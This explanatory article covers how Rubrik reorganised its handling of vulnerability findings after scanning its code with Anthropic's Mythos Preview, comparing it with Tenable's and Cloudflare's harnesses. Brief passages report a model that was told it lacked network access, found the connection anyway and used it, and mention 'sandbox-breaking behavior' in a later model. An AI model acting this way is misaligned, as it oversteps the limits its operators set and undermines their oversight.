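# How Rubrik rebuilt its code review after scanning its software with Anthropic's Mythos Preview

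## Rubrik, Mythos Preview and how software flaws are handled

In June 2026 the data-recovery company Rubrik gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, and began scanning its own software with it. The scans found so many possible problems that the company's first instinct was to assign more reviewers. In a post published on 13 August, Rubrik's chief technology officer, Arvind Nithrakashyap, wrote that adding reviewers was not the solution and that the company had rethought how the model's reports reach its engineers (Rubrik, 2026).

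### What Rubrik sells

Rubrik, a listed company in Palo Alto, California, keeps protected copies of other organisations' data and restores them when something goes wrong. When Rubrik (2026) announced on 2 June that it had gained access to Mythos Preview, it described its Security Cloud product as a way to secure, monitor and recover data, identities and workloads across cloud services. Identities here are the accounts and permissions that determine who can log in to what, and workloads are running applications. The company also sells tools that monitor AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and undo their mistakes.

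According to Virtualization Review's *Rubrik Taps Anthropic's Mythos Preview to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*, Rubrik relies on copies that are immutable (nobody can alter them) and air-gapped (kept apart from the customer's ordinary network). If an attacker encrypts or deletes a customer's files, the customer can go back to a clean copy instead of paying a ransom.

A flaw in Rubrik's backup software is more serious than a similar flaw in most programs, because backup software has to read almost everything it protects and stores a second copy of it. An intruder who gained control of it might reach data from many systems at once, and might also damage the copies the customer needed to recover. Nithrakashyap wrote that many customers rely on Rubrik as a "last line" of recovery.

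### From discovery to an installed patch

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not allow. Someone must discover the flaw, triage it, write a patch and release it, and users must install the patch before the danger ends. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update on the programme through which Rubrik got Mythos Preview, describes how these steps work for open-source software. This is freely available code that volunteers often maintain and that many commercial products build on.

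Discovery produces findings, which are only suspected flaws. Triage means deciding which findings are real, how serious they are and which to handle first. Anthropic or an outside security firm first reproduces the problem to confirm that it happens as the model described, and reassesses its severity. The reviewers then check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers, the people responsible for the code. A finding that passes these checks is called a validated issue.

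Some findings turn out, when checked, not to be vulnerabilities, for instance because another part of the program already rejects the harmful input. Disproving one of these false positives can take an engineer as long as confirming a real flaw, so a tool that produces many of them may create more work than its real findings are worth. Anthropic wrote that by the spring of 2026 open-source maintainers were facing a deluge of poor AI-generated bug reports. The company judges its results by the true positive rate, the share of checked findings that prove real, which statisticians call precision. This rate does not measure how many flaws the tool missed.

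Severity is a rating of how much harm a vulnerability could do, usually low, medium, high or critical. It depends on factors such as how easily an attacker could reach the flaw and what they would gain from it. A flaw can be real but too minor to need urgent attention. Mythos Preview estimates the severity of the flaws it finds, and in Anthropic's open-source work, reviewers confirmed a good number of flaws as real but rated them lower than the model had.

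Remediating a vulnerability means removing it, usually with a patch, which is a change to the code that someone has to write, test for side effects and release in a new version. The flaw is gone only where the new version is running. A company that offers its software as an online service can update its own servers, but customers who run the software themselves each have to install the update. Anthropic noted that there is often a long lag before most of them do.

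Because of that lag, security researchers practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell a software's maintainers about a flaw privately and publish the details only after giving them time to fix it. Anthropic follows a convention of publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that is sooner. For flaws that were still unfixed when it announced the model, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone can use it later to check that the text existed in that form. Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has reported and adds the details of each when its disclosure window closes.

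Rubrik scanned its own code, so it doesn't have to wait for an outside volunteer to fix the flaws. Anthropic said this is a large part of why businesses patch their own code faster than open-source projects do. Disclosure still requires discretion, though. In May, Anthropic withheld most details of its partners' findings because publishing them would have put users at risk, and any vendor whose customers are still running unpatched software has the same reason to withhold details.

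### Reviewing changes and scanning existing code

Programmers already use the word "review" to mean ordinary code review, in which a second engineer, or increasingly an AI system, reads a proposed change before the author merges it into the main body of the code. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has run an AI reviewer on tens of thousands of these proposed changes, called merge requests, and the system blocks a merge when it detects a serious problem. The code under review is small and new, its author is available to answer questions, and a flaw stopped at this point never reaches a customer.

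Rubrik's team instead began by running Mythos Preview over whole repositories, the stores in which a company keeps its code. The scan covered every file, without assuming where flaws might be. Such code may have passed an ordinary review years ago and may be running at customers' sites today, and the engineer who wrote it may have left. The findings also arrive in bulk and can't be tied to a single change. Rubrik therefore rebuilt its review of findings, the process between the model reporting a possible flaw in existing code and an engineer receiving something to fix. Its August post does not discuss how the company checks new changes before merging them.

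### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, its programme that gives selected organisations models of this class to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic wrote on the launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its security skills to its strength in coding and reasoning. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human steering.

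The examples Anthropic chose to publish were flaws that earlier methods had long missed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw. In the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model found several vulnerabilities that an attacker could combine to take full control of a machine. Such combinations complicate triage because flaws that look minor individually may be serious together. The maintainers have since patched all three examples.

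Anthropic sells the model, so results from outside the company deserve more weight than its own description. Two notable ones, both cited by Anthropic in May, come from the UK's AI Security Institute and Mozilla. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the launch. The difference is large, although the comparison was not controlled, since the two versions differ and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

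Attackers could use the same skills, so Anthropic withheld the model from general release. In April it wrote that it would first need safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and in May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards yet. In June it predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and it wanted defenders to use that time.

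The launch page lists eleven partners besides Anthropic: the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic later put the initial group at about 50. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model, and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits make scanning cheap for partners but do not pay for the engineers who have to check the results.

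By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and Anthropic wrote that the work of verifying, disclosing and patching them now limited progress. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, provided that each met the company's security requirements. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations. They included operators in power, water and healthcare, and many were vendors whose code many other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it gave no separate estimate for Rubrik.

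Rubrik was admitted with this group and announced its admission the same day. SiliconANGLE's *A month with Anthropic’s Mythos left Rubrik rethinking remediation* (2026) confirmed that it was part of the group. The company planned to use the model to identify, vet and patch potential vulnerabilities across its products. Virtualization Review noted that this was internal testing, not a feature for customers.

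### Access since June

Rubrik's August post concerns Mythos Preview, which already had a successor by then. On 9 June Anthropic offered everyone with access to Mythos Preview an upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, which it described as comparable or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. It released the same underlying model to the public under the name Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that pass security-related requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company could comply only by switching them off for every customer. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. The order did not cover Anthropic's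 other models, so there is no reason to think it interrupted Rubrik's work with Mythos Preview.

A much larger group of companies gained indirect access to Mythos 5 on 21 August, when Anthropic began using it to run Claude Security, a scanning service for customers on its Enterprise plan. The customer selects a repository, and the service returns each finding with a category of weakness, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. A person must review and approve every patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access, because a user who receives only findings and patches cannot steer the model towards an attack. Businesses that never joined Project Glasswing can now also produce the kind of queue that Rubrik had to deal with.

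Direct access still requires approval. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for models with fewer restrictions (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The program has three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Existing members of Project Glasswing move to Specialized Access.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it, while everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with strong safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026), compared with 78.3%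 for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). The test covered only known flaws, but Mozilla's experience suggests that the model is also better at finding new ones. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1, although each earlier round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

Claude Security now also runs on Mythos 5.2, which Enterprise customers can use there without separate approval. Rubrik has also moved beyond internal testing and lists a product, Code Guardian, that applies Mythos to a secure copy of a customer's code. The company therefore now has a commercial interest in the method it described in August.

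## What Rubrik has said in public, and what can be checked

Almost everything known about Rubrik's scans comes from Rubrik. The company announced its access to Mythos Preview on 2 June 2026, gave its one detailed account on 13 August and has since mentioned the work briefly to investors. There is no known public count of the flaws found or fixed. Outsiders can still compare Rubrik's statements with one another, with the press coverage and with what the company was selling at the time.

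### The announcements of June 2026

Rubrik published a press release and a blog post on 2 June. In the release, chief executive Bipul Sinha said Rubrik was "proactively purging potential vulnerabilities" before anyone could use them against the company. "Purging" is a strong word for flaws that are only suspected. The release doesn't give a start date for the testing or an example of a flaw Rubrik had fixed, so Sinha's statement is better evidence of the company's intentions than of its results.

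In the blog post, Rubrik (2026) wrote that the model would help it find vulnerabilities in its platform quickly and reduce the risk to customers. It also promised, as a member of Project Glasswing, to "share our findings back to the industry". In much of the rest of the post, Rubrik made the case for its main business. It argued that the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from months to seconds, that some attacks will always succeed, and that the only thing worth measuring now is how fast an organisation can recover. It cited no evidence for the figure of seconds.

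Sinha made the same argument four weeks later. In *Rubrik CEO*, an interview for the trade publication CRN, Alspach (2026) quoted him as saying that cybersecurity as the industry had built it over 20 or 30 years "is dead". Sinha wanted "fast patching and fast recovery" in its place. Scanning one's own code helps with patching, and Rubrik's established products help with recovery.

Virtualization Review wrote that this was not a feature for customers, but neither Rubrik's release nor its blog post rules out a product. Rubrik was offering one by the end of August.

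### The August post and its press coverage

The only detailed account is Nithrakashyap's 13 August post, *Rubrik's First Month in Project Glasswing*. It appeared ten weeks after the June announcement, and Rubrik has not said which dates the month covers. The team may have started late, or the month may have ended well before publication.

The post outlines the work. A small group of engineers and security staff built a harness, the software that surrounds the model and controls its steps. After the whole-repository scans, the group ran narrower ones guided by the early results. Nithrakashyap reported far fewer validated, high-priority issues than raw findings, and wrote that engineers remain responsible for every fix except those for certain types of flaw.

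SiliconANGLE covered the post the same day. That evening the trade outlet SC Media published a brief, *Rubrik rebuilds code review pipeline after AI model finds numerous security flaws* (2026), based on SiliconANGLE's article. SiliconANGLE's wording was firmer than the post's, and SC Media's was firmer still.

| Claim | Rubrik's post | SiliconANGLE | SC Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the model found | It "has the potential to find large volumes of potential security issues" | A month of scanning surfaced "so many potential security issues" | "Numerous security flaws" in the headline; "potential security issues" and "so many vulnerabilities" in the text |
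| What Rubrik changed | It had to "rethink what the pipeline was doing" | It "rebuilt its review pipeline" | It "rebuilt its code review pipeline" |
| Why it did not add reviewers | More reviewers were a first instinct, but "adding capacity was not the fix" | It rebuilt the pipeline "rather than hire reviewers" | It overhauled the process "rather than scale up human review efforts" |
| How far filtering cut the findings | A "significant reduction", without figures | The same, noting the lack of figures | A "substantial reduction", noting the lack of figures |
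| Where automated repair stops | At types of flaw that machines cannot fix reliably | The same | At "critical issues" |

In Rubrik's post, Nithrakashyap wrote about what the model could find in a large body of code but never stated how much it had found in Rubrik's. Other passages imply a large number. Nithrakashyap mentioned the difficulty of working "at these volumes", and a team with a handful of findings would hardly have considered a bigger queue and more reviewers. SiliconANGLE therefore made a fair inference, but presented it as something Rubrik had said.

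The SC Media headline goes beyond the evidence, because Rubrik has not disclosed how many of the potential issues it confirmed. There may well have been numerous real flaws, but none of the three texts shows that there were.

The change from "rethink" to "rebuilt" is easier to defend. Nithrakashyap wrote about building a harness and a pipeline for remediation, so the team clearly made something new. But the post doesn't describe Rubrik's earlier process, so outsiders can't tell how much of it survived. Readers could also mistake SC Media's phrase "code review pipeline" for the ordinary review of new code.

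SC Media made two further mistakes in condensing the story. Rubrik decides which repairs to automate by the type of flaw and how reliably a machine can fix it. SC Media gave severity as the dividing line, which the post doesn't do. SC Media also wrote that patching had been a challenge across industries including power, water and healthcare. In SiliconANGLE's article, the figures on slow patching concern open-source projects, and those industries appear only in a list of organisations that joined the programme in June.

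SC Media relied on SiliconANGLE, which relied on the post, so the three texts provide one account of events and no independent confirmation. SiliconANGLE's most useful addition was a warning that Rubrik had released no vulnerability counts or fix rates and had set no date for doing so.

### What Rubrik has told investors

Two weeks after the post, on 27 August, Rubrik reported its results for the quarter ending in July. Sinha mentioned the model again, this time to explain demand for the company's products. In the accompanying statement, Rubrik (2026) said that Mythos and other frontier models had "fundamentally changed the cybersecurity landscape", and that its products met the resulting need for faster recovery and for control over AI agents.

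On the earnings call, Sinha also told investors that Rubrik had built "a complete harness to close the loop" between discovering vulnerabilities and patching code, according to a transcript on Webull, a trading platform. This is the furthest Rubrik is known to have gone in describing the project as finished. Two weeks earlier, Nithrakashyap had written more cautiously that automated repair covered only a chosen subset of flaws and that people handled the rest. The two accounts are compatible if Sinha's loop includes those people, but an investor who heard only the call could easily have assumed that the system found and fixed flaws without human help.

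A listed company has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors, which makes the claim somewhat more credible. But the claim is too general to test, because Rubrik could have "closed the loop" after patching any number of flaws.

Rubrik reported results again on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Rubrik Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as Subscription Growth Slows* (2026) covered revenue and the company's forecast for the year.

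### What Rubrik has not disclosed

Rubrik has not disclosed how many findings there were, how severe they were, how many were false positives or which products they affected. It also has not disclosed how many fixes it has shipped, how long a fix takes or what the project cost. Nithrakashyap called the team "relatively small" without giving a headcount, and the post contains no measure of how much code the team scanned.

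Without such figures, nobody outside the company can judge how well the new process works. A "significant reduction" could mean a cut from 200 findings to 100 or from 10,000 to 50.

Rubrik's public statements leave out the most about repairs. Nithrakashyap, the technology chief, explained in the post who is responsible for which kind of fix, but didn't say that Rubrik had released a patch for a flaw the model found. Rubrik very probably has, since it controls its own code and patching was one of its stated aims in June. But customers who run Rubrik's software themselves can't tell from these statements whether an update they have postponed would fix one of those flaws.

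Software companies publish security advisories to tell customers about a flaw and which version fixes it. No known Rubrik advisory credits Mythos, but this is weak evidence that the scans produced no fixes. Companies don't have to say in an advisory how they found the flaw, and they often publish none for an online service they have already repaired on their own servers.

Rubrik has a good reason to withhold some of this. Describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, and even hinting that there were many findings in one component would show them where to look.

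That reason applies much less to totals. Cloudflare, which also tested Mythos Preview on its own code, published totals without revealing the flaws behind them. Mozilla gave the number of vulnerabilities it had fixed in one version of Firefox, and Anthropic gave a total for the serious flaws its partners had found. An attacker who learns that a company has fixed 300 flaws still doesn't know where any unfixed ones are. The cost of the scans and the average time to fix a flaw would help an attacker even less.

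Totals do have drawbacks. A large number of unfixed flaws might encourage attackers to look for them, and a breakdown by product would narrow the search. Customers could also misread a high count as a sign of bad software when it may reflect a thorough scan. Rubrik could avoid most of these problems by counting only flaws that it has fixed and that customers have had time to patch.

The argument for silence also weakens over time. Rubrik has no obligation to apply Anthropic's 90-day disclosure convention to its own code, but if it did, the period would have ended by 11 November for everything the team had found before the August post. By early December, protecting customers could still justify withholding particular details, but it does not explain well why Rubrik has published no figures at all.

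### The promise to share findings

How far Rubrik has kept its June promise depends on what it meant by "findings". It has published no suspected flaws. It probably meant lessons, though, since few software vendors would offer to publish suspected flaws in their own products.

On that more generous reading, the August post partly fulfills the promise. Another security team could learn from it to scan everything first and narrow the search later, to build information about the business into the harness instead of relying on written instructions to the model, and to expect hard decisions about what to automate. But that team could not repeat Rubrik's work, because Nithrakashyap did not publish the categories Rubrik used to sort flaws or how it verified them. The team also could not tell from the post whether Rubrik's approach works better than a simpler one.

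Rubrik may have shared more in private with other companies in Project Glasswing. Nithrakashyap thanked them for being "generous in sharing their early lessons". Such sharing would help the roughly 200 organisations in the programme, but the June promise was to the industry, most of which has no access to those conversations.

SiliconANGLE reported that Nithrakashyap closed the post by inviting other teams doing similar work to compare notes. The version on Rubrik's website contains no such invitation and ends with praise for colleagues and a remark about vigilance. Rubrik may have edited the post, or the reporter may have worked from an earlier draft. Such an invitation would have been an offer to share more, but nothing public is known to have come of it.

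### Rubrik's business with Anthropic

Rubrik was building a business around Anthropic's models while it scanned its own code. A week after announcing its access to Mythos Preview, it launched a version of its Agent Cloud product for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two Anthropic tools in which AI agents write software and do office work (Rubrik, 2026). The product shows customers what their agents can access, reverses unwanted actions and restores an agent's settings if someone tampers with them. It also keeps copies of a customer's code outside the repository. *Agentic Cyber Resilience for Claude*, Rubrik's product page, offers to restore a whole organisation's code with one click after an agent or an attacker has destroyed it.

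Two days later Rubrik recruited other firms to help sell the product. *Rubrik launches Project Hourglass with six partners* (Tarre, 2026) lists the first partners as Cognizant, Deloitte, LTM, HCLTech, NTT Data and Wipro, all of which install and connect technology for large organisations. Project Hourglass is Rubrik's own sales alliance and has no role in Anthropic's similarly named Project Glasswing.

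Rubrik also uses Anthropic's models in its products. Its assistant, Rubrik AI, combines them with the company's knowledge of data recovery to help customers respond to serious incidents. In a September announcement carried by ITWeb's *Rubrik brings agentic AI to cyber recovery with launch of Rubrik MCP* (2026), the company said that one third of its customers trusted the assistant. The executive it quoted was Nithrakashyap, who wrote the August post.

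Code Guardian is the product closest to the internal project. By late August, Rubrik was offering it on its website as a way to use Mythos to "red-team your code from a secure copy", meaning to test the code by attacking it as an adversary would. In its announcement, Rubrik described Code Guardian as a custom harness for Claude Mythos 5 that works on an air-gapped copy of the customer's repository. Rubrik's established business is keeping such copies, and it had been selling this service for code since June, so a scanning service was a natural addition.

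Anthropic had allowed for products of this kind on 21 August, when it announced that it was working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their tools. As in Claude Security, users of those tools receive only the results. Anthropic did not name Rubrik in that post, but the Code Guardian announcement quotes Michael Moore, evidently speaking for Anthropic, as calling Rubrik "one of the partners we are working with" to give defenders these capabilities. His statement supports Rubrik's claim to a close working relationship with Anthropic, but it does not confirm anything about the scans of Rubrik's own software.

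Rubrik does not claim in the opening of the announcement that Code Guardian grew out of those scans. The two projects are closely similar, though. Rubrik built a harness around a Mythos model in both, and the announcement's title includes a promise to "prioritize cyber risks", which was also the internal team's goal. Rubrik may well have reused some of the work, but it could not have reused all of it, because the internal harness contains information about Rubrik's own business and the threats it faces, which would be of little use in scanning a bank's or a hospital's code. A customer therefore can't treat the August post as evidence that Code Guardian works, and the post includes no performance figures even for the internal version.

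In October Rubrik added Code Guardian to what its Project Hourglass partners sell and brought in three more partners, AHEAD, Trace3 and WWT. It is unclear how much any of this earns. EconoTimes put Rubrik's revenue at $461.5 million in the quarter it reported on 30 November, up from $350.2 million a year earlier, but that total does not separate out products connected with Claude.

These ties give Rubrik a reason to present its experience in a way that suits its business. Nithrakashyap's main conclusion in the August post was that the engineering around the model was the hard part of the project. That conclusion helps a company that sells such engineering, especially now that any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can run Mythos 5 scans through Claude Security without Rubrik. The post does not mention Code Guardian, though Rubrik was probably already planning it, since it was offering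 the product about two weeks later.

The post is also entirely positive about Anthropic, which Nithrakashyap called "a great partner", and doesn't criticize the model's output. Anthropic had been more open in May about the model's tendency to overrate severity. A customer that had checked many findings would presumably have noticed similar errors, and describing them would have been among the most useful things Rubrik could share.

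Some parts of the post are more credible because they do little to help sales. Nithrakashyap admitted that the company's first instinct had been wrong and that it had deliberately automated less than it could have. A company concerned only with marketing would more likely have claimed that its system fixed everything by itself.

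## The software around the model: context, repeated scans and cost

Nithrakashyap wrote that the engineering around the model was the hard part, by which he mostly meant work on the harness. Rubrik has published little about its own harness, but Anthropic has released a working example. Tenable, a security software company that is also in Project Glasswing, has described how it scanned its own code with Mythos Preview and what the scans cost.

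### What a harness does

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can't open a file, run a program or retain information from earlier sessions. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it a task and some code. When the model outputs a request to search a file or run a test (a tool call), the harness carries it out and returns the result. The harness also limits how long the model can continue, saves what it reports and passes that to the next step.

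In *Mythos*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, O'Connor and Roccia include the prompts in the harness, as well as the tools and the limits on what the model may do. By their definition, a ready-made coding agent such as Claude Code is also a harness, though its makers designed it mainly for writing software.

Rubrik's harness manages tool calls and checkpoints. Rubrik has not said whether a checkpoint is a point where the software saves its progress or a test that must be passed before the work continues. The harness also gives the model business and security context, along with the company's trust boundaries, which are the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one.

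A model can't work out much of this from the code. For example, a program that reads a settings file without checking it is dangerous if strangers can edit the file but harmless if only the company's administrators can, and the code may look the same either way.

### Anthropic's reference harness

Anthropic released its example on 22 May 2026, eleven days before Rubrik announced that it had joined the programme. Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026) is "a reference, not a product", and the company does not maintain it. It looks for memory flaws in programs written in C and C++, which are errors that let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Its automated pipeline has seven stages:

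1. **Build.** The harness compiles the program together with a detector that reports memory errors as they happen.
2. **Reconnaissance.** An agent reads the code and divides it into areas worth searching separately.
3. **Find.** Several agents search those areas in parallel, each isolated from the others, until they can make the program crash reliably.
4. **Verify.** A separate agent tries to reproduce each crash in a fresh environment. It receives the finder's proof but none of its reasoning.
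5. **Deduplicate.** Another agent compares the crash with flaws already on record and discards repeats.
6. **Report.** An agent describes how an attacker could reach the flaw and how serious it is.
7. **Patch.** An agent proposes a fix, and others test it.

The crash makes this design fairly easy to automate, because it is evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. But many flaws never cause a crash. For example, a backup program can let the wrong customer open a file and keep running normally. Anyone adapting the harness to such flaws has to choose another signal. Anthropic also warned that triage and patching remain unsolved problems that need "real engineering time".

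The accompanying guide, *Using LLMs to secure source code* (Yan and Dattani, 2026), puts two steps before scanning. A team first writes a threat model, which describes what the system must protect, from whom and where. It then builds a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where agents can safely test suspected flaws. The team usually does both once per codebase and revisits them when the system changes. Discovery, verification, triage and patching then repeat in a loop.

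Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, ran Anthropic's reference harness with Claude Opus 4.8 on an old version of wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library. They checked its findings against 64 vulnerabilities that the library's maintainers had since disclosed. Anthropic's harness found 15 of them, OpenAI's security harness found 22 with GPT-5.5, and IBM's own found 33 with a much smaller model. These scores don't show which design is best, because each harness ran a different model and IBM was testing its own tool on a single program. They do suggest that a team using the reference harness with its default settings should expect to miss many vulnerabilities.

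Rubrik has not said whether it started from Anthropic's harness or wrote its own from nothing.

### Wide scans first, then narrow ones

Rubrik scanned every file before narrowing its search. Engineers tend to look hardest where flaws have turned up before, and a full scan keeps a team from searching only where it expects to find them. Rubrik then used patterns in the early results to guide narrower scans, which let the model examine suspicious code more closely.

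To scan "every file", Rubrik probably ran many small searches that together covered the code, though it has not described how it divided the work. A single session could hardly have read everything. Cloudflare estimated that one agent working on a repository of a hundred thousand lines usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of it before filling its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Cloudflare also found that the model wandered when told simply to find vulnerabilities in a repository, and did much better when given one type of flaw, one function and a description of the surrounding system.

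Early findings are a sensible guide to later searches because programmers repeat mistakes and copy one another's code. Yan and Dattani described a team that turned hundreds of past security fixes into short hints about what flaws in its code tend to look like. The team then asked the model whether each fix was complete and had been applied everywhere else it was needed. This turned up three exploitable flaws in an hour.

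The model may spend each round searching for more of what it already finds easily. Cloudflare noticed that Mythos Preview drifted towards types of attack that had already worked, so it added a stage that sends thinly searched areas back for another pass. Nithrakashyap did not mention a similar step. If Rubrik's later scans only followed the patterns of earlier findings, they may have skipped components where the first scan found nothing.

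### "Prompts drift"

Nithrakashyap argued that Rubrik's business context, security context and threat model had to be built into the harness, the software around the model. He wrote that "prompts drift" and harness architecture doesn't. Context built into the harness applies to every scan, without anyone having to word it well each time.

The complaint about prompts is fair because engineers copy, shorten and adapt them for each task, so two teams can soon be scanning with different instructions. Even small differences can matter. Cloudflare reported that Mythos Preview refused to research one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, even though the code was the same.

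Rules are best enforced by the system around the model rather than by the prompt. Yan and Dattani described a team that told the model it had no network access when it did. The model discovered the connection and used it to fetch material from GitHub. Disconnecting the network would have prevented this. *The VibeSec Reckoning*, an article on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, also distinguishes between a prompt, which is a suggestion, and an enforced check, which is a gate.

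Context is harder to enforce. A harness can use it to decide which code to scan or which findings to drop, but any context meant to guide the model's reasoning has to reach the model as text. Rubrik's context therefore probably ends up in a prompt that software assembles from a source the company maintains. Every scan then gets the same information, though the model may use it differently each time.

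Reasonable evidence suggests that the information helps. Yan and Dattani wrote that the most common cause of false positives is a model that doesn't understand the system's trust boundaries. One team they worked with had a false positive rate of 40%, even though its findings were reproducible and came with working proofs. The developers rejected those 40% because the flaws lay outside the project's threat model. This is an anecdote from a company that sells the model, but it fits Rubrik's argument closely.

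*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports a more controlled test, with mixed results. The researchers scanned one production codebase with four models, first with a minimal prompt and then with a detailed prompt and a map of how the program's functions connect. They scored each model on the confirmed flaws it found, weighted by severity. The richer set-up raised the smallest model's score by 86% but that of the strongest, GPT-5.5, by only 2%. GPT-5.5's rate of false reports did fall, from 10.0% to 5.3%.

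A strong model can probably work out such a map by reading the code, so we can't learn much from this result about supplying facts that the code doesn't contain. In another test, closer to Rubrik's case, they added the project's documentation and deployment files to the detailed prompt, and all four models found fewer confirmed flaws than with the detailed prompt alone. The comparison is weak because they ran each version only twice, and two of the models had used far more computing in the runs without the documents. Still, it is a reason to choose context carefully instead of supplying everything the company has.

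The larger problem with fixed context is that it goes out of date. This tends to happen to the instruction files that programmers already keep in their repositories for coding agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed after they were added. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), Treude and Baltes found that 23.0% of 356 repositories had references to code that no longer existed. Wrong lines can also survive later edits to the same file, a problem that *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines.

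Agents tend to treat these files as correct. In one case, an outdated rule called for amounts of money to be floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. Agents followed it even though the existing code correctly used whole cents.

In a security scan, the same kind of error could be harder to notice. Suppose a harness records that a service is reachable only from inside the company, and a year later someone connects the service to the internet. Every scan will then underrate flaws in that service, and repeating the scan won't expose the mistake because each run uses the same wrong assumption. Engineers will eventually complain about false alarms caused by an overly cautious assumption, but they get no such signal when an assumption is too trusting.

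Keeping the context in one place at least makes it easier to correct. In a talk with the same title as the guide, Yan (2026) described an agent that rated a flaw as likely to be attacked because it had no information about a firewall. A human reviewer lowered the rating and recorded the firewall so that later scans would take it into account. That record is useful only while the firewall stays in place. Yan and Dattani advise teams to store the threat model with the code and update it when the code changes, but a firewall may change without any change to the code.

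Software can catch some outdated documentation. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a detector that warns an agent when source files have changed but the matching documentation has not. Its developers built it for a project in which outdated documents had misled agents at least twice.

Harnesses can also become outdated as models improve. Yan often cuts prompts by about half after a big improvement in a model, because detailed instructions that helped the old model now restrict the new one. Architecture can become wrong without changing, though Nithrakashyap is right that it doesn't drift by itself. Rubrik has not said who maintains its context or how often they check it.

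### Tenable's month with Mythos Preview

The closest published comparison is Tenable's *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), which appeared on 3 August, ten days before Rubrik's post. Tenable's internal security team also used the model on the company's own code for about a month and concluded, as Rubrik did, that the harness mattered more than the model. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

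The team first tried the cheapest option, asking an ordinary coding agent to find bugs, but this failed. A coding agent follows one idea through to the end, which suits building a feature, but a search for vulnerabilities has to pursue many theories at once, most of them wrong. On a complex service, the agent also used up most of its context window working out how the system fitted together, leaving little for the search.

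Tenable built its harness to do three jobs that the model could not do alone:

- **Saving state.** The harness records which parts of the code it has already cleared, so a run that fails after six hours can resume instead of starting again.
- **Running narrow searches in parallel.** About fifty agents work at once, each looking for one type of attack in one component, so that none has to hold the whole system in its context window.
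- **Reasoning across repositories.** A flaw may sit in one service while the only way for an attacker to reach it runs through another, three services away. An agent that sees a single repository can't make the connection.

Cloudflare had given much the same explanation eleven weeks earlier. It too had started with a coding agent and ended up running about fifty narrow searches at a time, with a separate stage for tracing flaws across repositories. The agreement is encouraging, but parts of Tenable's post resemble Cloudflare's so closely that the two may not be independent.

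Tenable's whole process depends on the threat model, which a person has to write. The harness uses it to choose which kinds of misuse to look for and where, then tests the suspected flaws against a running copy of the software to confirm or reject them. Tenable wrote that with a blank threat model, the AI model produced "confident, plausible, wrong output at machine speed". The company therefore wants its most senior expert, "not the most available one", to write the threat model and revise it after every pass.

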